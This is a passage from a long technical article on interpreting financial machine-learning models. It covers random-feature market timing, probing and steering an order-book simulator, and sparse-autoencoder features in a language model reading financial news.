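The bracket contains the 12 weights and no returns. The penalty *z* would change the weights, but the forecast would still be a weighted sum of past returns.

The bracket depends on the features only through products that multiply one month's features by another's and add up the results. Since sin *a* sin *b* + cos *a* cos *b* = cos(*a* − *b*), each product is, up to a constant that cancels, an average of 6,000 cosines. With so many random draws, the average settles very close to

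*k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−2‖*x* − *y*‖²),

where *x* and *y* are the original predictors in the two months and ‖*x* − *y*‖² is the sum of their squared differences. This number measures similarity. It equals 1 if the predictors are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The 12,000 features therefore affect the forecast only through 78 similarities, one for each pair among the 12 past months and today.

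Most of the predictors change slowly, so in a 12-month window the latest month probably has the dividend yield closest to today's, and its return usually gets the most weight. The result resembles momentum trading, which means buying after prices have risen and selling after they have fallen. When the predictors are volatile, every past month is less similar to today, so the weights shrink. Nagel calls the combination volatility-timed momentum.

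A three-month window is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the similarity is 0.5 for months one apart, 0.4 for months two apart and 0.3 for months three apart, which corresponds to squared distances of about 0.35, 0.46 and 0.60. If *w*₁ is the weight on the latest month's return, the formula requires

*w*₁ + 0.5*w*₂ + 0.4*w*₃ = 0.5

0.5*w*₁ + *w*₂ + 0.5*w*₃ = 0.4

0.4*w*₁ + 0.5*w*₂ + *w*₃ = 0.3.

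The solution is *w*₁ = 0.39, *w*₂ = 0.18 and *w*₃ = 0.06. If the predictors become more volatile and all the squared distances double, each similarity is squared. The similarities become 0.25, 0.16 and 0.09, and the weights fall by almost half.

| Month | Return | Weight, calm predictors | Weight, volatile predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | +3% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| One earlier | +1% | 0.18 | 0.10 |
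| Two earlier | −1% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| **Forecast** | | **+1.29%** | **+0.73%** |

Suppose instead that the three returns were +3%, −3% and +3%. With calm predictors, the model uses the same three weights and forecasts a gain of 0.80%, whereas a person looking for a pattern might expect a fall next. Training has adjusted all 12,000 coefficients to fit these returns, but it has not changed how the model turns past returns into a forecast.

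The actual model is slightly more complicated. Last month's return is one of the 15 predictors, so returns do have some influence on the similarities. Kelly and colleagues also rescaled every feature within each window, which makes the similarity formula inexact. Nagel has no exact replacement, but he found that adding 0.69 times the average similarity to each of today's similarities comes very close, with a correlation of 0.99 between the approximate and actual weights on the latest month.

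### Testing the two accounts

Kelly and colleagues had considered momentum themselves. They thanked Nagel, who edited the journal, for pointing out that slow-moving predictors could produce it. In an appendix, they wrote the forecast as a weighted sum of past returns and compared the model's strategy with a standard 12-month momentum strategy. Momentum explained only 17% of the variation in the model's returns and about 31% of its average return. They concluded that the model mainly exploited fast-moving predictors in nonlinear ways.

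The standard momentum strategy doesn't respond to the volatility of the predictors, though. Nagel therefore wrote down a rule that does:

position = 0.05 × (1/σ²) × (12*r*₁ + 11*r*₂ + … + *r*₁₂)/78,

where *r*₁ is the latest return and σ² is the average variance of the 15 predictors over the past year. The rule has no coefficients to train. Its information ratio was 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the almost unpenalised random-feature model. After Nagel accounted for the rule's returns as well as the market's, the model's unexplained return fell by about two-thirds and its t-statistic fell from 2.4 to 0.9. The remaining third could be chance or a small real advantage, and this test can't tell which.

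A strategy can resemble momentum because it has detected momentum in the data or because it would follow momentum in any data. To tell which, Nagel added an artificial component to the market's returns so that gains tended to precede losses, then retrained the model. A model that could detect the pattern's direction should have changed its behaviour, and one whose trades were unrelated to the pattern should have earned roughly nothing. The retrained model kept following momentum and lost money, with an information ratio of −0.19. The t-statistic was −1.8, so the loss alone isn't conclusive, but the algebra does predict a loss.

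Nagel next kept the real returns and removed most of the information in the predictors. He modelled each predictor as its previous value plus a surprise, then flipped a coin each month to decide whether to reverse the sign of the surprise. An unexpected jump in inflation might become an unexpected fall of the same size. The altered predictors still moved slowly and were volatile at the same times as the originals. Their direction was mostly meaningless, but the model's performance hardly changed.

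| Data used | Random-feature model | Momentum rule |
|---|---|---|
| Actual returns and predictors | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Returns altered to reverse | −0.19 | −0.43 |
| Predictors with random signs | 0.23 | 0.39 |

*Information ratios relative to the market, from Nagel.*

These results also suggest a more mundane explanation for the model's smaller positions before recessions. Predictor volatility tends to rise as a recession approaches, which reduces the weights and therefore the position. The model would also reduce its position if volatility rose before a boom.

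### The reply and the later evidence

Kelly and Malamud (2025) maintain in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* that the criticisms have little bearing on the original theory or findings. Part of their evidence is a placebo test, which Nagel describes, in which they replaced the predictors with artificial ones that moved just as slowly but had constant volatility. The model no longer performed well, though it should have if slow movement alone had produced the profits.

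Nagel replies that holding volatility constant also removes the volatility timing. His coin flips preserve it, as he concedes, and the profits remain. The two tests are compatible, and together they suggest that the profits depend heavily on when the predictors are volatile and very little on which way they move. Kelly and Malamud can fairly call predictor volatility real information about the market, but the formula makes the model invest less when predictors are volatile, whether or not that has been profitable in the training window.

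Kelly and Malamud also object to the benchmark. As Guo and colleagues report their argument, volatility-timed momentum was not an established strategy, and Nagel arrived at it by studying the model. The objection is serious because an investor using random features in 1950 would have traded on a profitable rule that nobody had written down, and explaining the profits 75 years later doesn't erase them. But the explanation does change what the investor should expect next. A model that had found the rule in the data might find a different one when markets change, whereas if the rule comes from the formula, the investor is betting that momentum will continue.

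Guo and colleagues try to avoid the benchmark problem by using a much older benchmark, the average return over the past 12 months. The original regression had no intercept, the constant term that would let a model forecast the average return without any predictors. When they added an intercept and kept *z* at 1,000, the strategy's returns had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a strategy that bets on the 12-month average. Elmore and Strauss (2025) also found a 97.5% correlation between heavily penalised random-feature forecasts and the 12-month average.

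Guo and colleagues then replaced the features in each window with a block from a randomly chosen period. The Sharpe ratio averaged 0.43 over 100 trials, the same as with the correct features, so the predictors seem to contribute nothing in this version of the model.

However, adding an intercept changes the model. Without one, the correlation with the 12-month-average strategy was only 0.50, and the return not explained by the market and this strategy had a t-statistic of 1.8. The 12-month average therefore explains the original model less completely than the modified one. Kelly and Malamud defend leaving out the intercept on the grounds that the average monthly return is close to zero, at 0.7%. Guo and colleagues answer that the regression used returns divided by their recent volatility, and that these scaled returns averaged 0.16, far enough from zero to matter. When they left out the intercept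 but subtracted each feature's average, so that the features could no longer stand in for a constant, the Sharpe ratio fell from 0.46 to 0.12.

Nagel also questions whether any model could learn so much from so little data. He assumes that returns really do depend on 12,000 features and that the analyst knows which ones. With a realistic amount of noise, training on 12 months of data would then yield an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.02. Even without noise, the ratio would reach only 0.10, because 12 months of data reveal only 12 directions in a space of 12,000. The calculation is not decisive, because it treats the features as unrelated and equally important, while the real ones all come from the same 15 predictors. Kelly and Malamud distinguish a model's nominal complexity from its effective complexity, and the learning problem may be much smaller when measured by effective complexity.

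The case for complexity is stronger where there is more data. *Complexity for the Pricing Kernel* (2025) uses many individual stocks, 30-year windows and up to 360,000 factors. Its largest model reduces pricing errors by 54.8% relative to a standard six-factor model. Nagel accepts that such windows can contain similar cases from the distant past, and that large models can beat arbitrarily simple ones. He also notes that in related work on individual stocks, 30-year windows gave better results than 12-month ones, as expected if the model was learning. The market-timing strategy, however, did slightly worse with ten-year windows than with one-year windows. In *The Virtue of Complexity Everywhere*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou also report gains from complexity in bonds, commodities, currencies and other markets. This is some evidence that the result in US stocks was not a fluke, but momentum may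 have been profitable in those markets too.

The two sides mostly disagree about how to interpret one historical success. Nagel's evidence that the model imposed its momentum pattern is convincing, at least for the almost unpenalised 12-month version he analysed. It is less certain whether the model has any further skill at timing the market. More US data may not settle this soon, because almost all the gains came before the 1970s. In Guo and colleagues' replication, the original specification's market-adjusted return had a t-statistic of only 1.3 from 1975 to 2020.

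### Why the formula predicts more than a ranking

Kelly and colleagues had also ranked the predictors by leaving out one at a time, refitting the model and recording how much R² fell. Last month's market return ranked first, with a fall of 1.9 percentage points, followed by two measures of bond returns. These are the three fastest-moving predictors, and the researchers took the ranking as evidence that the model exploited short-term changes in them.

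The ranking also fits Nagel's account. Fast-moving predictors contribute much of the distance between neighbouring months, so removing one changes the similarities and every weight that depends on them. Someone with only the ranking could not have worked out that the model would bet the wrong way in a market with reversals, and would probably have expected scrambled predictors to ruin its performance.

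The researchers' response curves came closer but were easy to misread. Kelly and colleagues varied one predictor at a time and found that each had some values at which the model forecast a gain and others at which the forecast was near zero. They interpreted this as the model judging when to take risks. But under the similarity formula, moving any predictor far from its recent values makes today unlike every month in the window, so all the weights shrink and the forecast approaches zero. The curves may therefore show how unfamiliar a value was, rather than whether it was good or bad for stocks.

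The formula predicts the model's behaviour in new conditions, and a person can do the calculation. A risk manager could compute the 12 weights each month and see roughly how the position would change after a 10% fall in the market. The manager would also know that the strategy would probably lose money if returns began to reverse, and that the model would not correct itself. The manager still could not be sure that momentum would be profitable next year, but would know that the firm was betting on it.

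This was possible because the model's random numbers stay fixed and training only solves a linear regression, which has an exact solution. The stock-return network also adjusts its earlier layers during training, so past returns help determine which months it treats as similar. The weights then depend on the returns, and Nagel's formula no longer separates the two. For such networks, researchers usually have to study the trained model directly, with probes and steering.

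## An order-book model examined from the inside

*Understanding the Inner Workings of a State-Space Foundation Model* (Mohl, Bismuth and colleagues, October 2026) uses probes and steering to study a neural network that generates stock-market orders. The study tests separately whether the network encodes a quantity, whether that quantity affects the network's predictions, and whether changes in those predictions affect the orders it generates. The network is a market simulator that holds no positions, earns no reward and sends nothing to a real exchange, so the study can't show how a trading agent pursues profit.

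### Earlier order-book models

Researchers had previously explained order-book models mostly by scoring their inputs. In *DeepLOB*, Zhang, Zohren and Roberts (2018) trained a network of about 60,000 weights to classify whether a stock's midpoint price would rise, fall or stay flat, using the latest 100 snapshots of the book with ten price levels on each side. After training on five London stocks, the network correctly classified the move over the next 20 book updates 70% of the time, and 69% of the time for five stocks it had not trained on.

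Zhang and colleagues used LIME to see what drove the forecasts. LIME is an attribution method that alters parts of one input and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the output. It highlighted areas of the order book that the researchers considered economically sensible.

Wu, Mahfouz and colleagues (2021), in *How Robust are Limit Order Book Representations under Data Perturbation?*, then found a serious weakness. They took data on five Helsinki stocks and added orders of the smallest allowed size at empty price levels behind the best bid and ask. These orders did not change the midpoint, so the correct answers stayed the same. But DeepLOB now answered "flat" almost every time, and its accuracy fell from 77.2% to 47.5%, about what it would have scored by always answering "flat".

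The cause was the input format. DeepLOB receives the book as a fixed list of slots: best ask, second-best ask and so on. A tiny order at an empty price level takes a slot and moves every level behind it down by one. In a made-up example by Wu and colleagues, orders totalling ten shares pushed about half of the original levels out of the model's input. A map of the areas that matter in an undisturbed book does not show this vulnerability.

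Later models generate the market's individual messages, which are new orders, cancellations and trades. *Generative AI for End-to-End Limit Order Book Modelling* (2023) introduced a model that writes these messages piece by piece, as a language model writes text, while separate software updates the order book. In *TradeFM* (2026), the software also feeds the new market state back to the model.

Researchers usually judge such simulators by their output. *LOB-Bench* (Nagy, Frey and colleagues, 2025) compares generated and real data on spreads, volumes, waiting times and the price response to different orders. In its tests, errors grew as models ran for longer on their own output. A good score means that the generated market resembles the recorded one, but very different internal calculations could produce the same resemblance.

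### A model that never receives the book

The model that Mohl and colleagues studied has 8.2 million weights. It trained on messages for Alphabet, Apple, Nvidia, Amazon, Meta, Tesla, Microsoft and AMD from 2022 to 2025. Each message becomes 26 tokens, the units the model reads and predicts, and a training window holds 500 messages, or 13,000 tokens. The model's only training task was to predict the next token. The messages describe changes to the order book, but the model never received the book itself.

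Earlier research gave reason to expect the model to encode the market anyway. Researchers had trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found that it encoded the positions of the pieces, though its input never included them. Markets are harder because the messages are noisy and many of the orders in the book arrived before the window began.

The model is a state-space model, a type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and carries information forward in a memory of fixed size. This memory is the recurrent state. In simplified form, each token updates it as follows:

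*h*ₜ = αₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + βₜ*u*ₜ₋₁ + γₜ*u*ₜ.

Here *h*ₜ is the state after token *t*, and *u*ₜ is the information that the token adds. The model recalculates αₜ, βₜ and γₜ for each token, and αₜ determines how much of the old state survives. If the state kept 98% of its contents after each message, half of a message's contribution would remain after about 34 messages.

The model has 13 layers. In each layer, eight units called heads each keep a table of 64 × 128 numbers, for a total of 65,536 per layer. For each token, the layers also pass one another a separate list of 256 numbers, called the residual stream. Researchers studying language models usually look there.

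### Order-flow imbalance

The main quantity that Mohl and colleagues looked for was order-flow imbalance, a measure of net buying pressure over a series of messages. If *P* and *q* are the best price and the number of shares available there, message *n* contributes

bid term = *q*ₙ · 1{*P*ₙ ≥ *P*ₙ₋₁} − *q*ₙ₋₁ · 1{*P*ₙ ≤ *P*ₙ₋₁}

ask term = *q*ₙ · 1{*P*ₙ ≤ *P*ₙ₋₁} − *q*ₙ₋₁ · 1{*P*ₙ ≥ *P*ₙ₋₁}

imbalance = Σ (bid term − ask term).

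The first line uses the best bid and the second uses the best ask. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. When the best price stays the same, each term is the change in the number of shares at that price.

Four messages to the small order book from the first section show how the sum works.

| Message | Best bid afterwards | Best ask afterwards | Contribution |
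|---|---|---|---|
| (Starting book) | 300 at $99.99 | 200 at $100.01 | |
| A buyer adds 100 shares at $99.99 | 400 at $99.99 | 200 at $100.01 | +100 |
| A seller cancels 50 shares at $100.01 | 400 at $99.99 | 150 at $100.01 | +50 |
| A buyer takes the last 150 shares at $100.01 | 400 at $99.99 | 400 at $100.02 | +150 |
| A seller sells 120 shares at $99.99 | 280 at $99.99 | 400 at $100.02 | −120 |
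| **Order-flow imbalance** | | | **+180** |

The best ask rises in the third message, so only the second half of the ask term applies. That half equals −150, and subtracting it gives +150.

Cont, Kukanov and Stoikov (2010) proposed this measure in *The price impact of order book events*. Across 50 US stocks, it explained an average of 65% of the variation in ten-second price changes. Part of the fit is built in, since a message that moves the best price also counts towards the imbalance. When Cont and colleagues left out such messages for some of the stocks, the imbalance explained between 35% and 60%. These figures relate the imbalance to price changes in the same ten seconds, so they don't imply that it can forecast the next ten.

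The imbalance over 500 messages is a good test of what the model has learned because no single message or snapshot contains it. The same final book can follow heavy buying or heavy selling, so the model has to keep some kind of tally to encode the imbalance.

### Probes and their controls

Mohl and colleagues tested the model on 2,014 windows of Alphabet messages from January 2026, after the training period. They recorded one layer's state near the end of each window, then fitted a ridge regression, the penalised regression used in the market-timing model, to predict the imbalance over the whole window from that state.

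With 65,536 inputs and about 2,000 examples, a regression can fit almost anything, so the researchers scored each probe on trading days left out of the fitting. They also ran a stricter test, fitting the probes only on days before the ones they were scored on. Compressing the state to 64 numbers first did not lower the score, which is further evidence against overfitting.

They compared the results with two baselines: a model with the same architecture but random weights, and a set of regressions on 28 features of the order book itself, such as its spread and the volume at each level.

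| Quantity | Trained model | Random twin | Book snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-flow imbalance | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Traded volume | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Volatility | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Half the bid–ask spread | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Shares on the ten best levels | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.64 |

*Out-of-sample R² of probes, from Mohl and colleagues. In the last two rows, the snapshot comes from the start of the window, because the final snapshot contains the answer.*

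The twin is an important control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which standard methods appeared to find social emotions in a dead fish. It gives a similar example from AI, in which a probe could use the internal numbers of an untrained language model to predict whether film reviews were positive.

Sometimes the control removes the whole finding. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), probes for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on a trained network that designs molecules and 0.581 on an untrained copy. Only the trained network could design useful molecules, so it had clearly learned something, but the probes didn't detect it.

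The order-book model passes this test easily for imbalance and traded volume, and less clearly for the spread, where the twin reaches 0.43. The book snapshots show that the model doesn't just reconstruct the current book and infer the recent flow from it. The stricter probe, using only earlier days, still scored 0.53 for imbalance. The model does worst on the number of shares waiting in the book, where a snapshot from 500 messages earlier gives a better estimate. Many of the waiting orders were placed before the window began, so no message in the window records them.

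Probe scores depended heavily on where in the model the researchers looked. In the residual stream, probes for imbalance, volume and volatility scored at most 0.06. Within the recurrent state, the score for imbalance peaked at 0.59 in the third layer, fell to almost zero in the middle layers and recovered to only 0.16 near the end. Three kinds of more flexible probe found the same dip. An auditor who checked only the residual stream, or only a middle layer, would have concluded that the model did not track order flow.

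Scoring the model's output could not replace examining its internals. During training, the model's realism score on LOB-Bench stopped improving after about a third of the run, while the probe for imbalance kept getting more accurate. Two versions of the model could therefore have the same realism score but differ considerably in what they encoded.

### A fading tally

The recurrent state is a weighted sum of what each token added to it, so Mohl and colleagues could work out each message's share of the sum. Nagel's formula for the market-timing model did something similar for past months. In the order-book model, however, the weights also depend on the messages, and there is no short formula for them.

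Across all layers, the newest message accounted for 58% of everything written to the state, but only 7% of the signal that the probe used for imbalance. The last 56 messages supplied half of that signal. In an exact count over 500 messages, it would take about 250 to supply half, so the model seems to keep a tally in which older messages gradually count for less.

Four of the eight heads in the third layer produce this tally. Their half-lives range from 28 to 66 messages, so they lose about 1% to 2.4% of their contents with each message. The other four lose nearly everything within one message. Training must have produced the long memory, because in the random twin no head in the probed layer had a half-life above ten messages, and the latest five messages supplied 89% of the probe's signal.

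This account is specific enough to suggest how the model might respond to spoofing. Suppose a trader adds 1,200 shares to the best bid and cancels them 50 messages later, while the best bid price stays the same. The true imbalance from these two messages is +1,200 − 1,200 = 0. In a tally with a half-life of 50 messages, the first contribution has shrunk to +600 by the time the cancellation adds −1,200. The tally ends at −600, which looks like selling pressure although nobody has traded. The heads may not add up order sizes this simply, and Mohl and colleagues did not test this. An overseer could do so by inserting such an order and its cancellation into recorded messages and checking whether the probe's reading turns negative.

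### Other stocks and sudden bursts

The model also encodes imbalance for stocks it wasn't trained on. For eight of the ten stocks tested, including JPMorgan and Oracle, which were absent from the training data, probes for imbalance scored between 0.26 and 0.60. The random twin scored at most 0.04 and the book snapshot at most 0.14. This is good evidence that the model learned something general about order flow. But a probe fitted to Alphabet might not work for Oracle, so an overseer who wanted to use a single probe for all stocks would have to test that separately.

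The two exceptions were Meta and Microsoft, for which the score was near zero even though the model had trained on both. Mohl and colleagues traced this to rare bursts of extreme imbalance. The probe scored lower on stocks whose most extreme 1% of windows made up a larger share of the variation. Across the training stocks, a linear fit of score against this share had an R² of 0.94. The fit is consistent with a probe that captures about 80% of the ordinary variation and very little of the bursts. Such a probe would score about 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 on a stock whose bursts made up half of the variation.

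When the researchers capped the extreme values, or scored the probe on ranking windows by buying pressure rather than measuring the amount, every stock reached at least 0.4. This suggests that the probe can generally tell more buying pressure from less but badly misjudges the size of bursts. Ranks may be enough for research on ordinary trading, but a risk manager would care most about the bursts, and the average score for Alphabet does not reveal the problem.

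### Steering the next message

The probes show that the state contains information about order flow. To find out whether the model uses it, Mohl and colleagues calculated the average state after the third of windows with the most buying pressure and subtracted the average state after the third with the most selling pressure. They then added multiples of this difference to the state at the end of a window, in all 13 layers at once. A dose of 1 adds the full difference, and a negative dose pushes towards selling.

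They did the same for traded volume and volatility. To avoid states that no real market would produce, they kept the doses between the 1st and 99th percentiles of real windows along each direction. They also repeated the test with 30 control directions of the same size, made by shuffling the window labels, and with one random direction.

First they measured the probabilities that the model assigned to the next message, comparing each steered run with an unsteered run on the same window. All three responses went the expected way and grew with the dose:

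- From the strongest selling push to the strongest buying push, the probability of a buy rose from 42% to 61%.
- From the lowest volume dose to the highest, the probability that the next message would be a trade rose from 0.2% to 9.0%.
- A strong push towards turbulence made the range of likely next prices about nine times as wide, and a push towards calm narrowed it.

The volume response must have been much steeper in some parts of the dose range than in others. The paper gives a factor of about 1.4 per unit of dose, which would compound to less than a 5-fold increase over the roughly 4.5 units covered, but the actual increase was 45-fold.

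The volatility result needs the most care because large pushes along the control directions also widened the range of likely prices, perhaps by putting the model into an unfamiliar state. Some of the ninefold increase may come from this general disturbance. A push toward calm narrowed the range, which is better evidence that the direction represents volatility, since general disturbance widened it. For order flow and volume, the average effect of the control directions was close to zero.

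### From probabilities to generated orders

In a second test, Mohl and colleagues steered the state, let the model generate 50 messages, and ran those messages through software that matches orders as an exchange would. The result was less clear-cut than in the first test.

| Steered quantity | Probe R² | Effect on next-message probabilities | Effect on the generated market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traded volume | 0.50 | Strong | Median volume of 1 share at the lowest dose, 25 with no push and 187 at the highest |
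| Order flow | 0.59 | Strong | More selling after selling pushes; no clear effect on the price |
| Volatility | 0.51 | Strong | None distinguishable from the control directions |

Order flow had the highest probe score of the three, but traded volume was the easiest to control. Volatility was as easy to decode as volume. Steering it made the model assign higher probabilities to large price moves, but did not make the generated prices more volatile.

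One reason may be that a single message affects volume more directly than volatility. A trade adds to volume immediately. To make prices volatile, a series of orders has to use up the shares at the best prices, and the model has to generate those orders in a suitable sequence. Steering volume did raise volatility, possibly because the extra trades removed shares from the book.

The push may also have worn off. The researchers applied it once, at the end of the recorded window, and every generated message then updated the state. Heads with a half-life of a few dozen messages would retain some of the push after 50 messages, but many others would lose it almost at once. Repeating the push at every message would help distinguish this explanation from the first.

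The volatility result is a warning to overseers who monitor a model's internal states. A monitor that read "high expected volatility" from the state would have been right about the model's next-message probabilities but wrong about the market the model then generated. The test of generated orders could have missed a small effect, though, because it is noisier and 50 messages is a short run.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a wider gap in a language model. Evidence suggests that people take more risk after a loss on paper and less after they have settled the loss. In Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, Walsh and Barkett found a direction that separated paper outcomes from settled ones, including in new prompts. They then steered along it while the model chose how much to bet, between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change in the bet was zero at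 every steering strength, and the average bet rose slightly whether they steered towards "settled" or towards "paper". However, the same steering barely changed the model's answers when they asked it directly whether an outcome was settled, so the direction may have been a poor way to manipulate the concept.

An accurate probe can find a poor direction for steering because it is trained only to predict a label. It will use anything correlated with the label, including numbers that later layers don't use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that separates true statements from false ones, similar to the deception probes discussed later. Switching off internal features that both the probe and the model used changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Switching off an equal number that only the probe used changed 6%, and switching off random ones changed 1%.

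*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) partly addresses this problem by restricting probes to directions that have a large effect on later layers. The restriction lowered the probes' median accuracy from 93.8% to 90.4% but made steering much more effective, especially in the early and middle layers. An overseer might reasonably accept the lower accuracy, because a restricted probe is more likely to detect something that affects what the model does.

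### Simulated markets with known answers

In real data, nobody knows the process that produced the orders. Two studies from 2026 avoid this problem by training models on artificial markets.

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Emergent Latent-State Computation under Stochastic Volatility*, simulated returns for six assets as

*r* = exp(*h*/2) × ε,

where ε is random noise and *h* is a hidden number that sets the volatility and moves in slow cycles. They trained small networks to predict each asset's next squared return from its last 21 returns. The networks never received *h*, but the researchers could compare it with the networks' internal numbers.

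In Huang and Wang's main model, a probe recovered the next value of *h* with an R² of about 0.9. The model's use of this information depended on how it was trained. With a training objective suited to volatility, the model's own output layer tracked *h* almost as well as the probe did (0.90 versus 0.91). With ordinary squared error, the output layer reached 0.75 and the probe 0.88, so some of the information in the model was not reaching the forecast. When they replaced that output layer with one based on a probe, the average absolute error fell by 0.7% to 5.3%, depending on the length of the volatility cycle, but squared error did not improve consistently.

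They also worked out roughly how the model estimated volatility when the cycles were long. It computed 64 weighted sums of the 21 returns and divided them by their overall length. A probe of the result scored 0.89. With either step missing, the score was about zero. When they removed the volatility direction just after the division, forecasts became clearly worse. Removing it at most later stages had little effect, even though probes could still detect volatility there.

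The formula in the paper is probably missing a constant, however. Reversing the sign of all 21 returns leaves the volatility unchanged but, according to the formula, reverses the sign of all 64 numbers. Any weighted sum of those numbers would change sign too, so it could not track volatility. Adding a constant to the 64 numbers before dividing, as standard network layers do, fixes this. The constant's share of the total then falls from most of it to almost none as returns grow, so that share indicates how volatile the asset has been.

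Huang and Wang's setting is favourable. The probe's score depends on volatility being extremely persistent, and when they made volatility slightly less persistent, R² fell from 0.87 to 0.29. The order-book researchers had no true hidden values to check against and calculated their targets from the recorded messages. But their steering test went further, following the effect into a generated market.

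In *What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?*, Acero (2026) trained models on data closer to real order flow, using order messages from four simulated markets with known settings. In the simplest market, he could calculate the best possible forecast of the next token, and the trained model's accuracy was almost identical to that forecast's.

Another market mixed four types of trader, including some who followed recent price trends. The messages did not identify the sender. A probe of the trained network estimated the share of trend followers with an R² of 0.92, compared with 0.42 for an untrained network and 0.52 for a regression on 22 standard statistics. But probes of the trained and untrained networks both reached 0.95 when estimating how far from the best price traders tended to place their orders. Acero treats such cases as controls, since they are not evidence of learning.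 He did not test whether steering these quantities changes the network's output.

His most useful result for an overseer is that variety in the training data mattered more than volume. He kept the number of tokens fixed and varied how many different market settings they came from. A model trained on a single setting had an average prediction error of 3.57 on new settings, against a best possible score of about 1.33. With 256 settings, the error fell to 1.34. More weights or more data of the same kind made little difference once the models had passed a modest size. Four years of messages from eight large US companies may therefore cover too few market conditions, and a simulator trained on them could be unreliable in a crash unlike anything in those years.

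### Weak forecasts and familiar concepts

The model's state encoded the current order flow but was of little use for predicting future prices. A probe for the change in the midpoint over the next 25 messages had an R² of about 0.04, and a regression on the visible book did about as well, at 0.036. In windows where the price moved, predictions from the state had the right direction 61.2% of the time, compared with 61.8% for predictions from the book. The state contained a little information about future order flow that the book lacked. It explained up to 5% of the variation in future order flow, compared with about 1% for the book, but this advantage disappeared after roughly 100 messages.

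An R² of 0.04 is not negligible in financial forecasting. These probes also test only what a simple readout of one frozen state can predict. Averaging many possible futures generated by the model might give better forecasts, but Mohl and colleagues did not try this.

A more serious limitation is that the study looked only for concepts market researchers already had. These were imbalance, volume, volatility, spread and depth, all standard quantities with known formulas. The study does not show how much of the model's behaviour these five quantities explain together, or how much depends on patterns that nobody has named. An overseer would especially want to know about those unnamed patterns, since firms already monitor the familiar quantities directly.

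Mohl and colleagues suggest using sparse autoencoders to search for such patterns, and other researchers have already applied these autoencoders to language models that read financial text. The features found in an order-book model would probably be harder to name, because the examples that activate them would be lists of hundreds of orders and cancellations instead of readable sentences.

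## Finding and changing concepts in a language model that reads financial news

In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to look for economic concepts in Gemma-2-9B, an open model Google released in 2024. They then strengthened or weakened some of these concepts to see how the model's forecasts changed. The model only classifies news, and fixed rules turn its answers into simulated trades, so this is a simpler case than a language model that places trades itself.

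### From internal numbers to features

Layer 20 of Gemma's residual stream holds 3,584 numbers for each token. Each of these numbers reflects many concepts. Google's ready-made sparse autoencoder expands this list, *r*, into 131,072 features, *z*, and then rebuilds it as *r̂*:

*z* = *f*(*W*ₑ*r* + *b*ₑ)

*r̂* = *W*_d *z* + *b*_d.

The *W*'s are tables of weights, the *b*'s are constants, and *f* sets weak activations to zero. Each column of *W*_d is one feature's direction, meaning what the feature adds to the rebuilt list per unit of activation. As Chen and colleagues write it, training minimises

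‖*r* − *r̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₀,

where ‖*z*‖₀ is the number of active features. The version in the first section penalised the total size of the features, while this one charges a fixed price, λ, for each active feature.

In a small example, the residual stream has two numbers, and three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Someone has named these features "interest rates", "profits" and "job cuts". A headline produces the residual stream *r* = (2.6, 4.3).

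| Active features | Rebuilt list | Squared error | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job cuts at 5 | (3, 4) | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.35 |
| Interest rates at 2.6, profits at 4.3 | (2.6, 4.3) | 0 | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| Profits at 0.83, job cuts at 4.33 | (2.6, 4.3) | 0 | 2.00 | 0.20 |

With λ = 1, the best description is "job cuts", with some error left over. With λ = 0.1, two different pairs of concepts tie for best. The model's internal numbers are the same in both cases, so the concepts that seem to be active depend partly on the value of λ the engineers chose.

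### Who names the features

Chen and colleagues started with 46 economic topics and scored each feature against them, whereas researchers usually start with a feature and have another language model name it from the passages that activate it most strongly. They had GPT write short phrases about each topic and recorded *A*, each feature's average activation on that topic's phrases. The feature's score for the topic is *A* × π, where π is the topic's share of the feature's above-average activation.

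With three topics, a feature might average 5 on hedging, 4 on derivatives and 0 on inflation. Its overall average is 3, so it is 2 above average on hedging and 1 above on derivatives. It scores 5 × ⅔ = 3.3 for hedging and 4 × ⅓ = 1.3 for derivatives, so it is named "hedging". The researchers discarded features that were not specific enough or scored too low, which left 7,278 named features, 5.6% of the total.

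The features' names are less precise than they sound. A feature can pass the cutoff even if its activation is spread over about ten topics. All the phrases were also about finance, so the procedure can't distinguish a feature for financial risk aversion from one for caution in general. The feature that Chen and colleagues used for risk aversion may be one for general caution, since Neuronpedia, a public catalogue that names features from general text, labels it "avoidance and caution in various contexts".

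To check the features' names, the researchers asked Gemma for three economic concepts while strengthening one feature at a time. Strengthening a "derivatives" feature produced words such as "option" and "straddle", and the words matched the name for nearly every topic. However, the researchers tested only the top three features for each topic, at most 138 of the 7,278. The test also shows only that strengthening a feature makes certain words more likely, not that the model uses the feature to work out what a piece of news means for prices.

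### Which concepts contribute to forecasts

Chen and colleagues gave Gemma articles published in the Wall Street Journal from 2000 to 2021 and asked whether each article would raise or lower one of fourteen economic quantities. They summarised each answer as ℓ = log(*p*(up)/*p*(down)). To calculate a feature's contribution, they multiplied its activation at each token by the slope of ℓ with respect to that activation, then added up the results over the article. For example, an activation of 4 and a slope of 0.05 at one token contribute 0.2, which multiplies the odds of "up" by about 1.22.

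Corporate finance concepts made up 61% of the contributions to forecasts of business investment. For the interest rate on top-rated corporate bonds, the largest groups were financial markets (31%) and macroeconomics (28%). These percentages are shares of only the contributions the researchers could name, so they exclude nearly 124,000 other features and whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. A sensible-looking breakdown also doesn't mean the forecast is good. The bond-rate forecasts had a correlation of only 0.09 with those of professional forecasters.

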